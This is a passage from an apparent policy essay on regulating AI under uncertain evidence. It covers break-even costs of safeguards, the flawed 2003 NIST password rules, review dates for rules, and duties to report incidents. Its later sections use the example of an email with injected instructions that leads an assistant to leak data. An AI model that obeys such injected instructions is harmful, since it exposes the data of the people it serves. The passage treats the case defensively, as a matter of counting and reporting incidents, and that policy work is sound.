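The consequences of crossing a threshold also matter. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply only to models above a certain computing cost, although they accept that cost is a poor measure of danger. A badly placed threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork if developers only have to register their models, but Casper and colleagues would want a careful analysis of costs and benefits if it prevented developers from releasing them.

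### Whether severe harms change the answer

All this may seem too cautious about catastrophes. Suppose a successful attack could cost £10 billion, and a measure that would prevent half of such losses costs £40 million a year. The break-even probability is

40 million / (10 billion × 0.5) = 0.8 percent

Even at such a high price, the measure would be worth buying at a probability too low to measure from experience. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 percent, three years would pass without one about 97 percent of the time. In a 2024 letter that Casper and colleagues quote, members of Congress opposed a California AI bill partly on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Officials can learn almost nothing about the risk of a rare catastrophe from that lack of evidence.

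The objection is therefore right that severe harm can justify costly action even when confidence is low. The climate scientists' guidance also allows for this. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report improbable but very damaging outcomes, and to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern.

But even a severe threat doesn't justify a measure that doesn't work. If the £40 million measure prevented only 1 percent of such losses, perhaps because attackers could switch to a model that anyone can download, the break-even probability would rise to 40 percent. Advocates of a costly rule can reasonably say that the probability of a disaster is unknown, but they still need evidence that the rule would reduce it. They should also set an upper limit on the loss and explain how it would happen, since a large enough figure would justify any measure.

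Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had no record of such attacks. They could relax the safeguards later if tests showed that the danger was smaller, which makes this an easier decision than a permanent restriction. Because the first attack may be catastrophic, it makes sense to add safeguards before one happens and reconsider them as evidence comes in.

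### The password rules of 2003

One well-known case shows how widely security guidance can spread when nobody reconsiders it soon enough. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote eight pages of advice on passwords. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) recounts that Burr recommended using a range of characters and changing passwords every 90 days. Organisations around the world adopted the advice.

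According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr looked for data on which to base his password guidance, found none available, and was under pressure to finish. The guidance acknowledged that there was little data on the passwords people choose under particular rules.

The guidance nevertheless contained precise numbers. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) describes a requirement for one security level that an attacker have no more than one chance in 16,384 of guessing a password. Administrators checked this by estimating entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. They counted 4 bits for the first character a user chose and 2 bits for each of the next seven, or 18 bits for an eight-character password. Each bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so 18 bits correspond to 262,144 possibilities.

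When a rule requires a capital letter and a number, people tend to put the capital at the front of the password and the number at the end, which gives an attacker a good place to start. By 2010 researchers had tried guessing programs on several collections of real passwords, the largest with more than 32 million. They concluded that even a correct entropy figure wouldn't show how well a system would resist guessing over the internet.

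NIST rewrote the guidance in June 2017 to recommend long, memorable phrases and fewer forced password changes. "Much of what I did I now regret," Burr told the Wall Street Journal. The blog Bentham's Gaze notes that the new version largely followed advice the NCSC had published two years earlier, and that the old rules had wasted the time of probably hundreds of millions of people. In its current guidance, NIST uses length in place of entropy and points out that phishing and keystroke logging work equally well on simple and complex passwords.

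NIST may still have been right to give some password advice in 2003, since administrators needed it and short, obvious passwords were a real weakness. But the case shows a problem with accepting weak evidence for a rule because it seems inexpensive. The password rules took little money to write and build into software, but most of the burden fell on users, whose time didn't appear in anyone's budget. A regulator has to count the time of everyone who must follow a rule. If 100 million people each spent ten extra minutes a year on the password rules, that would come to nearly 17 million hours a year.

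The written password rules were also easy to reverse, but organisations were slow to stop using them because they had built them into their systems and policies. The rewrite came fourteen years after the first version and at least seven years after the tests on real passwords.

### Review dates

A review date can shorten such delays if it comes with a question that evidence could answer. For the password rules, that question might have been whether they made people's passwords harder for attackers to guess. For a rule requiring assistants to have an injection filter, it could be the comparison of data losses suggested earlier. Officials should also state in advance what result would make them drop the rule, so that they can't explain that result away later.

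The review date should also have consequences. A provision could lapse unless someone renews it with new evidence, which puts the burden on those who want to keep it. This suits a numerical threshold or a recommended tool supported by laboratory tests, and two years may be long enough given how quickly models change. It would be a bad idea for security updates or access controls, where the evidence is strong and an accidental lapse would do harm. The UK code doesn't grade the evidence for each provision, but a code could do so and set the review dates accordingly.

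Frequent reviews also require companies to follow the changes, and some will put off spending money to comply with a rule that might lapse. This is another reason to reserve early review dates for provisions with weak support.

### Duties to report incidents

Reviews need data, but companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it. Bengio and colleagues list incident reporting as one way to gather more evidence on AI risks, but note that risk management remains largely voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions are starting to require parts of it by law. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a requirement that AI developers report incidents, and Brazil had proposed one.

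A duty to report incidents has to specify who reports, what counts as an incident and who receives the report. If an email containing injected instructions causes an assistant to leak data, the company using the assistant may notice the theft, while the developer has the logs that show how it happened, so both might have to report. A good form would also record how the attack began, so that officials could count the incident as both an injection and a data leak.

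Companies should also have to say how many assistants they run, and to report even when they have had no incidents. Suppose 1,000 similar companies, each facing the risk in the earlier example, report for one year. If none has lost data through an injection, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent for the yearly probability of such a loss. That is below the break-even point of all three controls, so none would be worth buying for this threat alone. If 50 of the companies report a loss, the probability is between about 3.7 and 6.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The £2,000 and £10,000 controls would then be worth buying, but not the £40,000 one.

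So a year of modest reporting could settle choices that laboratory attacks cannot, however many are run. If each return cost £200 to prepare, the companies would pay £200,000 in total, far less than the £44 million in the earlier example. However, real data would never be as good as an exact estimate.

The result depends on victims noticing thefts. If companies detected only one theft in ten, a year without any reports would put the upper bound at 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent, and the two cheaper controls would again be uncertain. Regulators could check the detection rate by planting fake passwords in the files of volunteer companies and counting how many leaks the companies find themselves. They would also have to limit how far others can use the reports in court, since companies that expect a lawsuit will be slow to look for incidents and careful about what they write down.
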